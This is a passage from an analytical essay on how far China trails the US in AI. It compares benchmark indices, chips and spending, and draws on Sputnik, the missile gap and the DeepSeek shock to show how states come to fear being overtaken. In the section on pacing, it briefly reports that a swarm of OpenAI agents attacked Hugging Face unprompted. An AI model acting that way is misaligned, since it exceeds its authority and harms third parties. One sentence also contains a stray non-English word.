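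The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model, rests on the same idea but uses whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. For each benchmark, it estimates how capable a model must be to score 50 per cent and how steeply scores rise with capability. The second estimate accounts for differences in how well benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones, which CAISI's simpler formula does not. The ECI also doesn't require every model to be tested on every benchmark. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

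The two methods agree on DeepSeek V4 Pro. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI scored it at 149.2, just below GPT-5. This agreement suggests that the eight-month figure isn't an artefact of CAISI's formula, although the results are not fully independent because the two organisations use some of the same public tests.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best-known commercial ranking, is instead a weighted average of test results, and its makers choose both the tests and the weights. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that tests of autonomous work and short programming problems made up 58 per cent of the weighting. He found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the American frontier on this index and between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on the ECI. He regards the Artificial Analysis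 index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as closer to general capability.

The tests in an index can also change. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gave Z.ai's new model 60 points on a nine-test version of the index. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that this score tied Moonshot's Kimi K3 and was three points below Claude Opus 5. In late November, after Artificial Analysis had revised its method, Tom's Hardware listed the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47 and the American leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65. Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to be much worse than Kimi K3, so most of the drop from 60 to 47 probably comes from the new scale. The increase in the gap from three points to 18 therefore reflects both American progress and the revised index, and separating the two requires testing the old models on the new version.

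Ranks are even less stable. Kimi K3 fell in the rankings because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A country can lose places this way without its own models getting worse.

### Why eight points can mean seven months or four

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models scored on average 8 points lower on the ECI than the best closed ones. (The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the trained model for anyone to download, and nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.) The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so at the leader's pace an 8-point gap should take about seven months to close (8 ÷ 14 × 12). Yet Epoch AI, which measured the gap, reported an average lag of four months in the same study.

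The measured lag depends on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This rule favours the open model. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

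A single model shows how much the rule matters. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and its score in the September data is 151.0. Here are four reasonable ways to date its lag behind the American frontier:

| Rule | Lag counted from | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| When the trend line through frontier models passed 151.0 | 31 August 2025 | 7.6 months |
| When the last frontier model it outscored came out | 7 October 2025 (GPT-5 Pro, 150.3) | 6.4 months |
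| When a higher-scoring model replaced that one | 18 November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1) | 5.0 months |
| The same, but a statistical tie counts as catching up | 11 December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1) | 4.3 months |

The last row assumes that Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.6 are statistically tied, which is likely because their uncertainty ranges overlap. Only the rule for measuring the lead changes from row to row. CAISI's estimate of eight months roughly follows the second rule, and Epoch's estimate of four months follows the fourth, so much of their apparent disagreement comes from defining the lead differently.

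Under the generous rule, the less a model has been tested, the better it can look. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a central score of 143.8, but its uncertainty range runs from 140.5 to 157.8, which is wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, released eleven weeks later. Epoch's study of open models did not include Qwen3-Max, whose weights Alibaba has not published, but any open model with few test results would benefit in the same way.

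Epoch used another rule for its average gap of seven months between the two countries, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. That comparison includes models only up to December 2025. The September data show a smaller gap for the following summer. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, against 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, the best American model then available. At a rate of 14 points a year, that difference of about 5 points equals a little over four months.

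### How far behind, and for how long

All these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A government worried about the future would rather know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position, which can be much longer. Scaling01 put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI, a score converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. Scaling01 then extended the trend of the best Chinese models and projected that they would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave a little under nine months.

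These projections depend heavily on the index. On the Artificial Analysis scale, Chinese models were improving faster than American ones, and scaling01's trend lines cross in late 2027, but on the ECI they never cross. In Fearon's model, what matters is the expected change in the balance, so an official in Washington who follows the Artificial Analysis index has a reason for alarm that one who follows the ECI does not, even though both could be looking at the same models. The trend lines are also fitted to only a handful of releases, so a single strong model can change their slope, and neither projection allows for a government cutting off chips or a laboratory finding a better method.

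### Unreleased models and familiar questions

Indices cover models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 suspects that American laboratories were holding back stronger systems that summer because they were unsure of the legal position. He also thinks that longer safety testing at American companies could add a month to the true gap. Epoch lists unreleased models among the reasons its figure for open models may understate their lag. Chinese companies can hold models back too, as Z.ai did when it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. A lag based on release dates partly reflects how cautious companies are. If American companies became more cautious, China would appear to catch up.

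Another problem is that developers train towards the tests. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies buy training data aimed at benchmarks where they trail. The practice is common in both countries, and it wouldn't distort the comparison if everyone did it equally. But Epoch says the evidence suggests they don't, because open models do worse than closed ones on tests with private questions.

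CAISI's results fit this pattern. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, but eight months behind on CAISI's suite, which included two tests that developers could not have studied in full. The choice of tests can make a model look stronger even without any special training. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but scaling01 notes that 24 of these tested vision or autonomous work and that none covered cybersecurity or serious mathematics. Epoch found that K3 was behind a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

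CAISI's method is also open to objections. It gives five fields equal weight, but for V4 it used only one test each for cyber and abstract reasoning. Those two tests, which are among the three on which V4 did worst, therefore carry two-fifths of the weight, while three mathematics tests on which it did well share one-fifth. CAISI also estimated V4's cyber score from a sample of the tasks. In tests of autonomous work, it capped the amount of text a model could process, a limit that would hurt a model more if it needed more attempts to reach an answer. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for reasons like this.

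V4 may also not have been China's best model that spring. Epoch scored Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, both from April, slightly higher. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China. It says it committed to its tests before seeing any results. That would prevent it from picking tests based on the results, but not from favoring fields in which American models are strong. Epoch's similar score for V4 is the best reason to think these problems did not change the estimate much.

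### Chips, money and people

Test scores measure existing models, so the resources used to build and run models are a better guide to what each country can build next and how many copies it can run. Measured by resources, the American lead is larger than it is on any benchmark, though its size again depends on what is counted.

The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* reported an estimate that China would spend $220 billion on AI in 2026, about a quarter of the $840 billion expected for the United States. The estimate came from a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. The Chinese total consists of $160 billion for capital equipment and $60 billion for training and running models. Most comparisons count only capital spending by the largest technology companies, and by that measure China spends about an eighth as much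 as the United States. The ratios differ because big technology companies account for a smaller share of the Chinese total. Since this Chinese estimate makes China look stronger than the usual comparison does, it deserves the same caution as an American agency's estimate that China lags.

Dollars also buy different things in the two countries. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, puts salaries at Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of those at American ones, so a given sum pays for more researchers. But because of export controls, Chinese companies can't freely spend their money on the best chips. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200:

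| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak calculations per second (quadrillions) | 2 | 50 | 25 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 19.2 to 22 | about 5 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 144 | 288 | 2 |

The first row matters most for training a model. The second row matters more when a model answers users, because the speed at which the chip can read its memory is often the limit. The Chinese chip is less far behind on that measure. Huawei could make up some of the difference by linking more chips together, if it can produce enough of them. Chinese companies have also rented computing power in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which a count of chips in China would miss.

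Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues that other resources often cited as Chinese advantages matter much less. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of China's consumption, and power is of little use for AI without chips. Of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's supposed wealth of data is mostly raw material for the first stage of training, where both countries rely on much the same internet, and Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content. The later stages need specialised data, which Chinese laboratories still have to buy. Her case is strongest on electricity, because a shortage of chips limits how much power AI can use. It is weaker on talent, because the number of researchers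 who stayed in America doesn't measure how many able ones China now trains at home, and DeepSeek managed with about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

Some researchers combine several measures into a single score. In *Quantifying the AI Gap*, Li and Yin (2025) score the United States at 68.1 out of 100 and China at 59.4, using seven categories weighted partly by expert judgement. The result depends on those weights because the gap varies by category. Rescaled to 100, the American score for technical performance is 86 and the Chinese score is 67. China leads by 70 to 41 on social impact, which covers the spread of AI through daily life, but trails by 89 to 53 on policy and governance, one of the two categories in which the American lead is largest. The index therefore counts better-developed AI law towards the American lead, although such law gives a country little leverage over a rival.

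### What countries do with AI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country with the best models may still fail to benefit from them. He argues that for *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity or computers, the advantage goes to the country that spreads the technology most widely through its economy, which usually takes decades. Many writers instead assume that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries. In the 1980s Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms put computers to wider use.

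In Ding's account, the deciding factor is a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to new settings, and star scientists matter less. If he is right, a seven-month lag at the frontier matters little because a technology takes decades to spread, and the number of hospitals and factories using AI well would be a better indicator than any benchmark. But his theory is based on three industrial revolutions, and AI could break the pattern if the models do much of the adapting that engineers did before.

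It isn't clear which country leads in use. Ding has argued that China is better at producing innovations than at spreading them. Li and Yin rate China well ahead in adoption, citing its mobile payments, its smart cities and its 51 per cent share of the world's new industrial robots in 2023, but most of these rely on older technology than the models in dispute. The Chinese think tank's growth figures don't settle the question, because they measure the effect of building data centres and not whether anyone uses them productively. The think tank attributes nearly 1.3 percentage points of American growth in 2026 to AI investment, and less than 0.4 points of Chinese growth.

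Price probably helps the Chinese side. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks for which CAISI compared costs. A cheaper model that is eight months behind may be used more widely than the best one, both in China and abroad, though it may not make its developer much money. Lea expects the Chinese AI industry to remain unprofitable until perhaps 2030 because of a price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models.

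Armed forces face a similar problem of adoption. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who gains from a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Expensive innovations favour rich states, while those that require new doctrine, careers and habits favour flexible armed forces, which are often not the inventor's. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies built a new way of fighting around it. Access to an AI model is cheap by military standards, but rebuilding a command staff around it is not easy for either country, so Horowitz's theory gives no reason to assume that the leader in models will also lead on the battlefield.

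There is little evidence on actual military use of AI. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts China's advanced systems three to 12 months behind American ones. It says they are already good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses have kept armed forces from deploying them widely. It bases part of its argument on SWE-Bench Pro, a test on which leading Chinese models scored within 5 to 10 percentage points of American ones, but the test measures programming, which is weak evidence of skill at planning a military campaign.

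### Power and prestige

A measure is relevant to power between states if a lead on it would let one government do something to the other that it otherwise could not. A difference of 2.3 points on LiveBench gives generals and diplomats no new options. It is useful to companies looking for customers and investors, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) presented the 3 per cent figure as the lowest on record.

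Cyber capability is the measure most clearly relevant to confrontation, because sabotage is one of the levels of confrontation. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in this field, performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. (Tom's Hardware appears to cite this result as a gap in general intelligence.) In principle, that gives the leader half a year to find weaknesses that the follower's models miss. The advantage could be smaller, though, because the comparison leaves out anything the two countries' intelligence services have built in secret, and because defenders can use the same months to repair their systems.

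A country's stock of advanced chips also affects its power, because it affects how soon the country can train its next model and limits how many copies of the current one it can run at once. If two states have equally capable models but one can run ten times as many copies, that state has an advantage that no benchmark measures.

Adoption matters most for long-run economic and military strength, but it changes slowly. In Fearon's model, states can adjust their bargains to slow shifts in power. A sudden jump in a capability that a government can use at once, such as breaking into a rival's networks, may add less to national power over twenty years and still be more dangerous, because it leaves less time to strike a new bargain.

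## How states come to believe they are being overtaken

Governments must guess from partial evidence which of them is gaining, and a false belief that a rival is pulling ahead can cause as much alarm and spending as a true one. The evidence on AI is poor. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* points out that the competing governments and companies have no incentive to disclose their progress or difficulties, so the true state of the competition usually stays hidden until some development reveals it.

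A development of this kind can alarm people far more than it changes the balance. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has overtaken her country, and then learns of a feat she considers three times as likely if the rival is ahead as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to 25 per cent. If she had thought so little of the rival that she considered the ratio to be 20 instead of three, the same news would raise her estimate to 69 per cent. So a government that thinks too little of its rival's abilities is liable to overestimate them after a single surprise.

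### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. It weighed 84 kilograms, and amateurs around the world could pick up its radio signal. Sputnik 2 followed a month later, weighing half a tonne and carrying a dog. In December the rocket for the first American attempt rose about a metre and exploded in front of television cameras. The United States reached orbit on 31 January 1958 with a 14-kilogram satellite.

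Sputnik was harmless, but the rocket that launched it, the R-7, was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The R-7 had first flown its full range in August 1957, and Moscow had announced the test. American intelligence had said earlier that year that a Soviet satellite was possible in 1957. The US government therefore learned little from the launch that it did not already have reason to believe, but the launch changed what voters, journalists and allies believed.

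Fear of a "missile gap" followed. American intelligence agencies tried to forecast how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have ready to fire, and their figures for about the middle of 1961 fell as the date approached:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Up to 500, in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
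| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

Even the last figure was probably too high, since historians usually count four operational R-7 launchers at the main base. Analysts corrected the estimates using photographs of Soviet territory from Corona, a secret satellite that dropped its film back to Earth. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, covered more ground than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. By September 1961, analysts had seen enough of the possible missile sites to rule out a large force.

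The early forecasts went wrong because analysts worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Moscow would build that many. But the R-7 missile was a poor weapon. It took hours to prepare, it could not stand fuelled for long, and each launch pad was enormous and costly. The Soviets built a handful and waited for a better missile. Premier Nikita Khrushchev hid the shortage by boasting. In 1959 he claimed that a single factory had turned out 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, and he backed his demands over Berlin with missiles he mostly did not have. He had the incentive to exaggerate that Fearon describes, and his boasts were convincing enough to provoke a much larger American build-up.

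Washington made many decisions before the photographs settled the matter. In November 1957 an advisory panel, the Gaither committee, proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, over half of it for fallout shelters. The total was more than a year's defence budget. President Eisenhower doubted the alarm and rejected most of the proposal, but he sped up missile programmes, set up the space agency NASA and the military research agency ARPA, and signed a law to fund the teaching of science and languages. He also agreed with NATO to station medium-range missiles in Europe, some of which went to Turkey. He could not publish his best evidence without revealing the U-2 flights, so John F. Kennedy was free to campaign on the missile gap in 1960. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and twice the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs.

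In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union, listing 600 heavy bombers, six missile submarines and dozens of ICBMs. The build-up continued anyway, reaching 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, conceded in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. He explained that planners had to allow for what the Soviet Union could build. However, the Air Force had wanted far more than 1,000 missiles, so the mistaken estimates may not fully explain the build-up.

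In 1957 the Soviet Union gained a rocket that could reach American cities in about half an hour, which no earlier enemy had. People inferred that it would soon have hundreds of these rockets, and therefore that it was becoming the stronger power. The forecast was wrong, and even if it had been right, the conclusion would have been doubtful because it ignored the American bombers.

### The DeepSeek shock

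Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, called the release of DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". DeepSeek, an offshoot of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, published the model on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in many steps before answering, a technique OpenAI had first shown in its o1 model four months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition and o1 scored 79.2 per cent. On a set of science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent and o1 scored 75.7 per cent. Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek charged about a twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for the same amount of output.

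The panic came from the claim that all this had cost less than $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model on which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. It said in the report that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips. Many commentators misleadingly compared this estimate for one training run with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

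On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, wiping nearly $600 billion off its value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors reasoned that if good models needed few chips, demand for chips would collapse. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that it made controls on chip exports "even more existentially important". He told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable developer for over a year. As in 1957, the people who had been watching closely were the least surprised. Amodei thought the change was that one Chinese company could now build models at or near the frontier, as three to five American companies already could.

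Low expectations made the surprise bigger for everyone else. A talk on the Sinica Podcast in April 2025 linked the reaction to a lingering stereotype of Chinese people as copycats, and noted that China already led in solar power, electric cars and high-speed rail. Someone who believes that Chinese engineers only copy can explain an original result only as a sudden leap.

Later evidence undercut most of the strong claims. Nvidia's shares recovered within months because companies kept buying chips. In the autumn of 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's best models trailed leading American ones, especially at programming and cyber tasks, and that one small American model did similar work for less money. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* concludes that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot's Kimi K2 gives strong evidence that Chinese developers use computing power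 more efficiently. The idea that export controls had failed also fits badly with what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024, which was that the company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips.

Still, R1 was evidence that Chinese developers were catching up. They had been more than a year behind as recently as the spring of 2024, but DeepSeek reproduced a new American method within months and published how it did so. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that DeepSeek's breakthrough cut a lag of two to three years to two or three months. Measurements also show the lag shrinking, but by less than he said.

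Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years because the evidence was secret, whereas outsiders could test R1 on the day it came out and read the caveats about its cost. This evidence corrected the figures, but the alarm lasted longer. Qian writes that many people in Washington still feel the DeepSeek shock nearly two years later.

### Why Americans fear losing a race they lead

American officials say both that the United States is ahead of China in AI and that it is in danger. In clips played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". These statements are compatible, but a state that was confident its rival was far behind would have less need to warn against losing.

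Qian explains the combination with what she calls the "but China" bundle, a set of arguments that people in Washington use against regulating AI. Half of the bundle concerns AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data), where people assume that China's advantages will soon speed up its progress. The other half concerns results such as commercial success, the popularity of open models and the spread of AI through the economy. Someone who learns that Chinese models are behind can still point out that China has more power stations or more robots, so no benchmark result can settle the matter.

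She finds that people misread these items in three ways: they treat a Chinese planning document as a record of achievement, count a resource as a capability, or take one example for the whole picture. A few famous researchers have returned from America, for instance, but many others stayed. The clearest case of a resource that doesn't translate into capability is raw data, which developers use mainly in the first stage of training. She cites SemiAnalysis, which estimates that this stage took 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and projects that it will take 7 per cent by late 2026. It expects the later stages' share to rise from about 5 per cent to 55 per cent over the same period.

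The opposing view is that these inputs will matter a lot if China ever gets enough chips. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200. It also reports that China has 39 nuclear plants under construction and the United States has none. Its author used to think China was better placed in the long run because chips were its one great constraint, and without that constraint it would have nearly every advantage. In testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan of Brookings named a second constraint, Chinese start-ups' shortage of capital.

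Much of this disagreement is about timing. Qian argues that talent, electricity and data could not change the outcome during a limited US slowdown, because chips would still be the bottleneck. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese planners expect to need ten years to catch up in chip production. Qian is probably right about a slowdown of two or three years, but electricity could become a decisive advantage over ten. Since states also react to shifts they expect, an official can reasonably worry about 2036, but that worry is not a reason to oppose a slowdown in 2027.

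Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a lag of a year or two in AI models while building AI into robots, drones and missile guidance ahead of the Americans. If that strategy worked, the spread of AI would itself be a form of national power, and Americans would be right to count it when judging who is ahead.

Qian calls the fear of being overtaken more psychological than technical, but there are two other possible explanations. First, a person can, without misperceiving anything, think China is unlikely to overtake the United States and still want a very large lead, because they believe the result of being overtaken would be terrible. Second, some people may find the fear useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies have used it since 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018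 Mark Zuckerberg, facing the Senate over a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restrictions would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War". Similarly, during the missile gap scare, the highest estimates of Soviet missiles came from the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own. A belief can be true even when it benefits the people who promote it, and some of these people surely hold it sincerely.

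### How large a lead would be enough

The size of the lead became a practical question in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He wants to give safety work time to catch up, and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

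But he also argues that if American companies slow down by more than the American lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Most estimates put that lead at between four and nine months, which by his own reasoning is too short for the year or two he hopes for. This is why he calls for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation as well as restraint. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a Russian state outlet's version of a Chinese report, quotes his hope that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

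Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from their policies that the answer was "the larger, the better". Amodei also wants the lead to be as large as possible. This rule sets no point at which to stop building the lead and start using it to slow down, and Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

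The rule's arithmetic is also flawed because it assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. They can train on the output of American models, reuse methods that others have proved, and learn from published work or from spies. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

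How much time the United States gains by slowing down depends on whether China slows too. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and halves its pace. If China continues at full speed, the lead lasts 14 months. American models make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so the slowdown gains seven months, as Amodei's rule predicts. If China's pace also falls by a quarter because it has less to follow, the lead lasts 28 months and the slowdown gains 14. The one-quarter figure is only illustrative, and China's pace might fall later or by less because it can keep learning from models that are already public.

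The ChinaTalk article adds that each step up in capability needs several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up some computing power sets a company back less than one might expect. If a step takes ten times the power, a company that gives up half its chips loses about three-tenths of a step. The article still concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would use up part of the lead, while delaying the release of finished models would probably preserve it. Amodei is therefore right that there is a limit, but he probably sets it too low.

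Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A lead large enough for the United States to relax would also frighten China, which is the security dilemma again. In Fearon's model, the prospect of a rapidly growing American lead would make China the declining state.

### How the balance looks from China

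Chinese officials and state media mostly rejected Amodei's essay as an attack. KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that fearmongering and vicious competition would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. A China Daily editorial, covered by Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, described the proposed slowdown as a response to Chinese competition, meant partly to slow China's advance, which would mean that it is the Americans who feel overtaken.

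Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, sounded much less confident. In an essay posted the day after Amodei's, he wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities rapidly and at scale, which posed "serious risks to my country's critical information infrastructure". KNBA reports that he cited the technology of Anthropic and OpenAI. He also feared that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system and ideology. A security minister, like an air force, has reasons to emphasise threats. But admitting weakness is better evidence of fear than accusing a rival, and Chen describes American capability itself, regardless of how Washington intends to use it.

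Chinese experts disagree about the gap as widely as Americans do. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a state research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable with the best foreign ones in basic capabilities. According to a second-hand summary by Stellar Moments, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, thinks the gap is widening. He reportedly said that publishing their models and doing well on the tests lets Chinese companies "feel good" about themselves. If the summary is accurate, Tang's pessimism counts for more than an official's optimism, because he has a model to sell and would gain by claiming parity.

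Many influential people in China also doubt that language models will grow into superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people in every field that matters strategically. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that this scepticism is more common there than in the United States. Some Chinese researchers expect more from combining AI with robotics. A sceptic would see an eight-month American lead in language models as only a commercial problem. This probably keeps Chinese fears lower than American essays suggest, but it also leaves Beijing open to a shock like the one Sputnik gave Americans. The despair of some Chinese engineers over Mythos in the spring of 2026 may have been a small example.

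Surveys are of limited help in judging whether a state believes it is being overtaken. The Freedom Frequency cites a Stanford survey in which 84 per cent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. That result measures attitudes to the technology rather than to a rival, and a країна's public can welcome AI while its security officials fear what other states will do with it. Polls can still matter indirectly, because leaders respond to what voters and allies believe, as Eisenhower did when he spent more than he thought necessary.

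Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst, thinks that Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Her reading of the dispute over slowing down, in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, fits both the hostile editorials and Chen's worry. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told KNBA that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. Each can also find real grounds for feeling behind. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford defines a lead as a set of tasks that a user can do with one country's models but not with the other's. American models can do some things that no Chinese model can. But someone who needs to run a strong model on their own machines, without the developer's permission, may find that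 only a Chinese one will do. If each government looks at the tasks that only the other country's models can do, both will conclude that they are losing.

### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about what follows from this uncertainty. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks AGI itself is less dangerous than the long period before it arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have or what they would do with it. In her view, this uncertainty drives the security dilemma. Her historical example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty accompanied crises in Korea, Berlin and Cuba. She therefore argues that faster development, if rivals can observe it, could be safer than slow, secretive development. She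 adds that once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how an opponent would probably interpret a blockade or a sanction.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, considers speed itself the danger. Companies under competitive pressure cut corners, and he points out that some now give outside testers only days or weeks with a new model, whereas developers once held models back for months. He expects states to do the same. Automated military systems could escalate a clash before any human understood it. And because a new model can change the strategic situation within weeks or months, a government might feel it had to strike before a rival's AI could neutralize its nuclear deterrent. (He calls this preemptive war, though by the usual definition it would be preventive.) The Cold War became somewhat stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thinking,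 and AI may not leave time for that. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that a mistaken belief that AI could neutralize a deterrent might be enough to prompt an attack.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so she sees a long and dangerous interval before it arrives that is worth shortening. Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the interval is already short, and shortening it further would mainly reduce the time for precautions. Their views on monitoring are similar. Both want governments to track computing power, and Kreps concedes that a state which opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage.

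The missile gap supports half of her argument. Ambiguity did great harm between 1957 and 1961, and the false belief that the United States was behind collapsed once analysts could count Soviet launchers in satellite photographs. But speed had nothing to do with correcting that belief. If the Soviet Union had raced to build missiles faster, the gap would have been real. The Cuban missile crisis also fits her argument poorly. It was the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, and it began a year after American analysts had learned that their country was far ahead. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles there partly because he knew how far behind he was.

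Better information would help most where the fear is false, as in 1960, or where people read far more into one number than its source supports, as in January 2025. It would help less when a government correctly sees that its rival is about to gain a large advantage quickly. Kreps's remedy is a faster race, which could produce the kind of rapid shift that leads a declining state to attack in Fearon's account, even if the race were fully visible.

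## What triggering events do: July 1914 and other crises

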